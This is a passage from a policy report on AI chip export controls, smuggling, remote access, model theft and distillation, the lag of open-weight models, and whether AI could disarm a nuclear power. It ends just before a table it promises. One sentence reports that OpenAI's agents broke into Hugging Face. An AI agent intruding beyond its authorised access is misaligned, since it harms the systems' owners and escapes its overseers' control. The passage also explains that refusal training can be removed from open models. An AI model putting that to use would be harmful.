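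Prosecutors have described smaller schemes in more detail. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never sold any property, to buy Nvidia chips for China. According to the indictment, 400 A100s reached China through Malaysia, and the authorities stopped two further shipments, of H100s and H200s. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with lying to suppliers about where AI servers would end up. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* connects that case to sales to Malaysia.

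A customer can also deceive a chip factory about who its chips are for. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned out to match one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips and that Huawei had them all. Each Ascend 910C processor uses two, so that would be enough for a million processors if none were defective, a far bigger leak than any documented case of smuggling. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which makes foundries assume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they have good evidence that it isn't.

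Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, put the number of AI chips smuggled in during 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Institute for Progress expects smuggling to provide 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. That is about 600,000 of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents the institute forecasts.

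### Renting chips abroad

Renting is a bigger source of compute than smuggling. The Institute for Progress expected renting to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, or almost 2.9 million H100-equivalents by the same calculation. A Chinese company sends its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and receives the results, so the chips never enter China.

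BIS long treated remote access to computing capacity as legal. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not an export, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. As sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance, TikTok's owner, a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies.

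The US government can cut off a Chinese customer's access to rented chips in a crisis, one advantage over smuggled chips, which it cannot recover. Until it cuts off access, the customer can train the same model on rented chips as on smuggled ones.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its main provision applies worldwide and requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. If the data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the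 exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

The other main provision concerns Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which according to the rule present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, in which case they only have to report the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, except for some preapproved companies.

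The limit of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is small next to the clusters of leading laboratories, but DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 similar chips could complete in about five months. A Chinese company might also rent just under the limit from several operators. Training one large model this way would be hard because BIS counts data centres together if they share computing work, but the company could run many small experiments without linking the data centres.

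Another possible gap is the exemption for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance and Alibaba need a great deal of compute for these systems. Operators must notify BIS and use the chips only for this purpose, but the same chips could be used overnight to train a language model, and officials in Washington would have trouble detecting it.

BIS's legal authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate this remote-access service. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already prohibited the service. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since companies had rented out chips for years believing they were obeying the law.

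But BIS may not need to win that argument. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and BIS can refuse future chips to those that don't. An operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips will probably comply even if its lawyers think it would win in court. Enforcement will be harder against operators willing to lie about their customers.

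### China's response

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But Beijing did not retaliate at once. A week later it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time only until 27 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping "a re-escalation switch". China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for earlier chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

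China can also pressure companies that must carry out the American rule. Its Decree 835 of April 2026 lets the authorities act against anyone who helps enforce foreign measures that Beijing considers improper, as Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* explains. A cloud company with business in China might therefore be punished there if it cuts off a Chinese customer, and lose its supply of chips if it doesn't.

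### Checking where a chip is

To help enforce the controls, some members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced processors. One method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. China's southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and could not be made to appear closer.

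A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the method needs servers near the places it checks, especially in northern Thailand, which is close to China. A smuggler could try to extract the key and put it in another device. He could also disconnect the chip. The seller would then know that the chip was missing but not where it was, and could refuse to supply that buyer again. Location checks would not stop a Chinese company from training its model on rented chips in Malaysia, because the checks would correctly show the chips to be in Malaysia.

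US officials have reportedly already hidden trackers in some shipments, and Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diversion. China dislikes these measures, and in July 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to put tracking in chips.

None of the main export control bills had become law by early December 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate had not. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* also describes the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making tools. Republican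 leaders could add some of these measures to the annual defence bill before Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Whether the controls have worked

The controls have probably made Chinese laboratories short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In its report on V3.2, a model from late 2025, DeepSeek blamed the model's narrower world knowledge on having less compute for training. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research on the next generation. Such statements could be excuses or attempts to get the rules relaxed. Companies' actions are better evidence,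 and Reuters reported that, shortly before the November rule, Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres.

The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than the chip shortage would suggest. Copying and the chips China bought while they were legal help explain this. The shortage may matter more if research increasingly consists of running large numbers of AI agents.

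The controls have probably also helped Chinese chipmakers. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve its chips. He has a financial interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound. A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei learns from working with these customers.

It is less clear how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, well before the first AI chip rule. Beijing also limited purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell them, so lifting the controls would not necessarily bring Nvidia's customers back. Huang could reply that Beijing restricts these purchases because it learned from four years of controls not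 to depend on American suppliers.

Export controls can leave China short of compute and still speed up its domestic chip production, because a ban takes effect at once while a new factory takes years to build. Suppose China makes 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Without controls, it would import another 3 million every year and increase its own production by 40% a year. With controls, it would import nothing, but the protected market would raise that growth to 80%. China would then add less compute each year than it would without controls until 2029, when the annual additions would be about level, and its total would be lower until 2031. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who expect AGI soon tend to favour chip controls more than people who expect it in 2040.

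Controls on chipmaking machines matter so much because they can slow China's growth. If a lack of good machines holds that growth to 60% a year, the export controls leave China with less total compute until 2033. If growth stays at 40%, China never makes up the loss. Restricting chips raises demand for Huawei's products, while restricting machines and memory limits how many it can make. So far the second effect seems stronger, since Huawei could sell more chips than it can produce. Blocking chips but selling China the machines would be the worst combination, because it would raise demand for Huawei's chips and help Huawei meet it.

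### Chips compared with uranium

Supporters of chip controls sometimes compare them to controls on nuclear material. Both target a scarce physical input that a state needs for a dangerous capability. Both also rely on a bottleneck, which is enrichment for uranium and the most advanced factories for chips.

Uranium is traceable because it gives off radiation, and its isotopes and impurities can reveal where it came from. Inspectors who wipe a surface in a nuclear plant can find particles too small to see and learn whether someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. They also weigh the material, seal containers and install cameras. Detecting a shielded piece of uranium in a truck is much harder, so inspectors rely mostly on tracking the material inside known plants.

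AI chips emit no distinctive signal, and a server full of them looks like any other server. But unlike fissile material, each chip can have a serial number and a secret key. Chips are also easier to count when they are made, because TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones. They are harder to track after they are sold, because thousands of companies own them and no international inspectors have the right to check.

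Chip controls can leak a fair amount and still achieve much of their purpose, because a small leak is much less dangerous with chips than with uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb, and that is only 0.25% of a ten-tonne stock. The same fraction of Nvidia's 2026 production is about 15,000 chips, which would be useful for research but far too few to match the largest American clusters. Stolen chips also wear out or become obsolete in a few years, while uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years.

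Civilian demand makes AI chips harder to control than uranium. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so governments can restrict weapons-grade uranium without shutting down the world's roughly 440 power reactors. AI chips have no such dividing line. A bank's chatbot, a hospital's image analysis and a military laboratory can all use the same H100, and so many businesses want AI chips that Nvidia alone makes millions a year. The 2023 limit also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

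Because a chip's type indicates little about what it will be used for, the United States increasingly has to control who uses chips and how many they use. This requires information about thousands of customers, and much of it comes from companies that profit from the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the Chinese market for AI at $50 billion, which is more legitimate business than any seller of highly enriched uranium has ever had at stake.

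## Stolen, imitated and openly released models

Export controls can keep AI chips out of a country, but a model trained on those chips elsewhere may still get in. A spy can steal its weights, a competitor can train an imitation on its answers, or its developer can publish the weights. The recipient then avoids much of the cost of developing such a model.

### What the recipient gets and what it still lacks

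Of the three routes, theft gives the recipient the most. Someone who steals a model's weights has the same model as its maker, even if the maker never released it, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The weights are also easy to move. DeepSeek's V3, for example, takes up about 700 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. A single server with eight H200s can run it.

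A thief still lacks the training data, the code and the people who could build the next version, so the copy immediately starts to go out of date. The thief also needs chips to use it at scale. If one server could run 100 agents at a time, matching the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would take 300 servers, or 2,400 chips. A terrorist group could hardly get that many. China has far more, but its chip shortage would still limit the experiments those agents could run.

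Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities cheaply. A developer writes questions that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the stronger model and records the answers, along with the reasoning if it can get it, then trains its own model to respond in the same way. DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model, to make much smaller models better at mathematics and coding.

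A distilled model is only an imitation, and its maker needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. The distilled model may be weak wherever the copier collected few good examples. The British and American government institutes that test AI models found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain the gap. One possible reason is that American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier with little to imitate.

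A company also cannot distil a model it cannot query. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a competitor then needs three months to collect its answers and train on them, the imitation is ready six months after the laboratory began using the original, whereas a thief could have the original on the first day.

Open release gives everyone the weights legally and for free. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Like someone who stole a model's weights, users of an open-weight model usually lack its training data. They also have to wait for a developer to release a model that is good enough.

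### How well laboratories protect their weights

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, introduced the security levels that many AI companies and officials now refer to. A laboratory at a given level can probably stop most attempts by attackers of the corresponding strength.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
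| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's SL5 is a level of security meant to withstand an attack by about a thousand skilled people with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND thought that no company could yet withstand such an attack, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

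Companies rarely claim a specific RAND level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its security should stop most thieves, including criminal groups, but was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. This corresponds roughly to SL2 or SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations do not show what level Google has achieved. No leading company is known to have claimed SL5, and outsiders would find such a claim hard to check.

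This is a serious weakness if a lead of a few months matters as much as the software feedback loop suggests. The models most worth stealing are those that do AI research, and states are the most likely to want to steal them.

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, though a successful thief would try to keep the theft secret. Smaller cases show that the risk is real. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood said he expected copying methods to escalate until China's security services gave them substantial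 support.

### The accusations of industrial-scale copying

American companies made most of the early accusations. In February 2026 OpenAI told the same House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities.

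The White House adopted the phrase on 23 April. In a memo reported by PBS (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that they used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

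Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The numbers below come from its February statement, a June letter described in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and a September report covered in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

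| Accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Announced in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12 million | – |

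The two Alibaba figures should not be added together because their periods overlap by about five weeks. The accounts also behaved very differently in the two counts, averaging about 1,200 exchanges each in the first and 43,000 in the second. Anthropic attributed the larger campaign to one coordinated effort because all the accounts used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning.

Copying on this scale is cheap. Exame reports that Fable, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, costs $50 per million tokens of output. At that price, 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $7.6 million. That many answers would be almost 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve its small models in 2025.

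Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days. In one, a user who Anthropic thought was probably connected to the Chinese military asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of street cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. If this is true, Moonshot also revealed details of Chinese surveillance to an American company.

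### The Chinese response and what outsiders could confirm

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said that Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but objects to copiers who use fraudulent accounts and break its terms of service. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

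DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in 2025, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible. V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, but this popular evidence of deliberate training is unreliable because the model could have learned to do so from ordinary web pages.

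Outsiders have confirmed very little because the account records are private. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in discrediting cheaper competitors. Still, three American developers and three government agencies have made similar accusations, so some large-scale copying probably took place. How much it helped is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's AI sector depends on it.

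There may soon be a better test of how much distillation helps Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new safeguards at Anthropic that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. If these safeguards work and other American companies adopt similar ones, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027, unless distillation never helped them much. But it is hard to block copiers without also blocking customers, because a request to fix a program looks the same from either.

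The US government has done less than its language suggests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in April that would authorise sanctions for extracting capabilities from American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation.

### How far open-weight models lag

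In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

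Four months is a generous figure for the open models because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025). By the stricter test it was at least five months behind at release, and the open models' lag kept growing until the next good open release.

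Epoch thinks the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Laboratories also don't release some of their best models, so Epoch's comparison cannot include them.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the leading open-weight models as four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the simulated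 attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Neither open model in AISI's test had needed to match the big jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will do so. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber ability at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is growing.

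### What such a lag does to nonproliferation

A government that wants to stay ahead of China cares about the gap between the two countries' models, but if it is worried about terrorists, it needs to know whether they can get a model good enough to cause a disaster. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes able to help an amateur carry out a dangerous attack. If open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a similar model from some point between May and August, even if the closed models are much better by then.

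Faster research would not solve this problem. In the earlier example, the leader moved at five times its former speed, so a four-month lead equalled 20 months of ordinary progress. That would be a large advantage over another state, but if the lag stayed the same, the terrorist would still wait four months, and the January model would have come earlier.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Whether it is long enough depends on what they have to prepare. Software companies can fix many flaws within months, particularly if they have early access to the best closed models, but their customers also have to install the fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Biological defences take much longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally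 fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval.

The cost of running a model offers little protection either. AISI spent about $85 on each long simulated attack with Opus 4.6, and estimates that one costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is less capable. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less. A small state could afford much more than a consumer graphics card. With a few servers it could run a hacking campaign or a surveillance programme, though it could not win an AI race.

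All this assumes that attackers lack only the model. That may be nearly true for a cyberattack, since the other steps can happen on a computer. A biological weapon would also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can still control some of those after the model has spread.

### The argument over restricting open weights

The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that publication is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. According to AISI, the developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, and users can often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

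Criminals already use open models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (cited in Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If a future model could help someone start a pandemic, a single release might be enough to cause one, and no later policy could undo the release.

Opponents of restriction can point to large existing benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and researchers can study its weights to make AI safer. Defenders also use these models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. A ban would also leave a few companies and two governments in control of a technology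 that every other country needs.

An American ban would achieve little by itself, because Chinese companies make most of the best open models. Uren reports that in August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. He finds a congressional report's warnings about the security risks of Chinese models "a bit handwavy" and prefers its proposal that the United States build up its own open models. That would reduce dependence on China but would not keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists.

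China may restrict its own models. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called in July for both open source and "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. It has since moved towards control. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the ban might also cover "world-leading" language models. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models.

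Removing a dangerous ability before release seems a better compromise than banning open weights, since most users would lose nothing they need. How long the protection lasts depends on the method. If a model is only trained to refuse, it still has the ability, and a user can bring it out with a little retraining. A model that never learned the skill is harder to misuse, though someone with enough data and chips could still teach it. The approach also needs both the American and Chinese governments to insist on it, because people around the world could download a model that a single developer released carelessly.

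### Why nuclear controls fit model weights badly

Nuclear controls work partly because enrichment is slow. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country to about 5,000 working centrifuges, so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Inspectors could notice an attempt early, and governments would have months to respond. Copying V3's weights takes an hour and a half, so a thief would probably finish before anyone noticed.

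A copied model is also much harder to recover than nuclear material. A state that gives away 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has that much less, and the recipient has only that amount to use or lose, whereas someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more copies at almost no cost. Police might seize one server without knowing whether other copies exist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

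Model weights are more like a bomb design than like uranium. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold Libya plans for a nuclear weapon, but Libya never built one because it lacked the fissile material. For AI, the scarce input is chips. Chip controls can therefore limit what a state does with a stolen model if it needs to run tens of thousands of agents and train successors, but they offer almost no protection against a group that needs only one server.

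## Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Most of the advantages in AI considered so far would leave a rival's nuclear weapons in place, and a state that can destroy its enemy's cities can refuse demands on anything it considers vital. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have an economic advantage over it of about 1,000 to one, but they rarely get it to do anything important against its will. If AI could disarm a nuclear power, that state would lose this means of refusing the AI leader's demands.

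*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of AI-enabled "superweapon". The first, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. The second would end mutual vulnerability, in which each side can destroy the other's cities no matter who strikes first. Examples include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not estimate their likelihood.

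The idea of a disarming first strike is older than modern AI. Mother Jones (2006) reported on a model by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in which a surprise American attack destroyed Russia's entire arsenal, even with weapons less accurate and reliable than expected. But a president deciding whether to attack needs more than a model. He must be confident that no warheads will land on his own cities, or so few that he can accept the damage.

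### Submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either noticing the other beforehand.

AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and filter out the noise of the sea. The sensors might include sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up a steel hull, and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, says satellites with lasers could also find even a stationary submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. That would be difficult. If clear ocean water absorbs 3% of the light per metre, a pulse that travels 200 metres down and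 back returns with about five millionths of its strength, even if the submarine reflects all the light that reaches it.

The attacker also has to keep track of each submarine after finding it. At a patrol speed of 9 kilometres an hour, a submarine that disappears for one hour could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres. After a day, the area grows to almost 150,000 square kilometres. Pimpale accepts that satellites would see submarines only occasionally, so he relies on underwater drones to follow them. AI could make the drones much better at operating alone, but they would still have to report their positions through water that blocks most radio signals.

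According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is America buying nuclear weapons to win a war or to prevent one?* (2024), American attack submarines shadowed Soviet missile submarines from port and throughout their patrols for much of the Cold War. Winter-Levy explains that Soviet submarines were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, he says, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack. Russia and China can now protect their submarines by keeping them close to home, and can mislead listeners by playing recorded submarine noise.

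### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also put nuclear missiles on large trucks. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them for these launchers almost immediately. China has displayed many of its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of pictures that could be used to train an AI system to recognise them.

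Shortening the delay between sighting a launcher and striking it would help the attacker a great deal. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead that explodes within three kilometres destroys it. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 2,800 square kilometres, and the attacker would need at least 100 warheads to cover it. With a delay of ten minutes, the area is a ninth as large, and 19 warheads would be enough. Launchers that must stay on roads would be easier to hit.

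AI can cut the time it takes to analyse an image, but the attacker's missile still has to fly to its target. The launcher can keep moving during the flight, so the attacker must either cover a large area or send new coordinates to the warhead on the way. The defender can also use simple countermeasures. Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence with Winter-Levy in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, mentions decoy launchers and netting over roads. In a crisis, the defender could shoot down satellites to create gaps in the attacker's coverage.

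These measures help only if the launchers have left their garrisons. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that a peacetime attack would be the most feasible, because Russian and Chinese launchers are normally parked at known bases. The attacker would then have to find only a handful of submarines, though it would also have to hit everything else before the defender could respond.

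### Command systems

An attacker could try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. AI could help by finding software flaws in early-warning and communication networks. Pimpale doubts that anyone could simply hack a country's warning system, but thinks AI might confuse it or make officials distrust it long enough to delay their response.

A cyberattack cannot reach equipment that isn't connected to a network. It also leaves the missiles intact, so the attacker would have to destroy them before the defender restored communications. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The attacker would also need to hide its access to the networks until the attack, since a defender who discovered it might treat it as the start of a war.

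Even a perfectly executed attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for commanders who conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed their country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy says was designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership had been destroyed.

### Missile defence

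The last route is to intercept any missiles that survive. A missile fired between Russia or China and the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive and travels at around 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict its path better, tell real warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors.

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each one, but it could engage only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. Pimpale therefore imagines around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If one in 500 were close enough to a missile field when the missiles took off, 200 could be used against them, which might be enough for a field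 of 100 silos if almost every interceptor hit.

Once a missile leaves the atmosphere, it can release decoys along with its warheads. A light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. AI might detect small differences in heat or movement between the two, but it would have to learn them from examples such as a rival's missile tests, which the rival has good reason to disguise.

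### How good a strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99%, its chance of destroying all 100 is still only about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a chance of about 99.95% against each.

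Missile defence makes the task much easier. The table assumes that each surviving launcher fires one missile with a single warhead.

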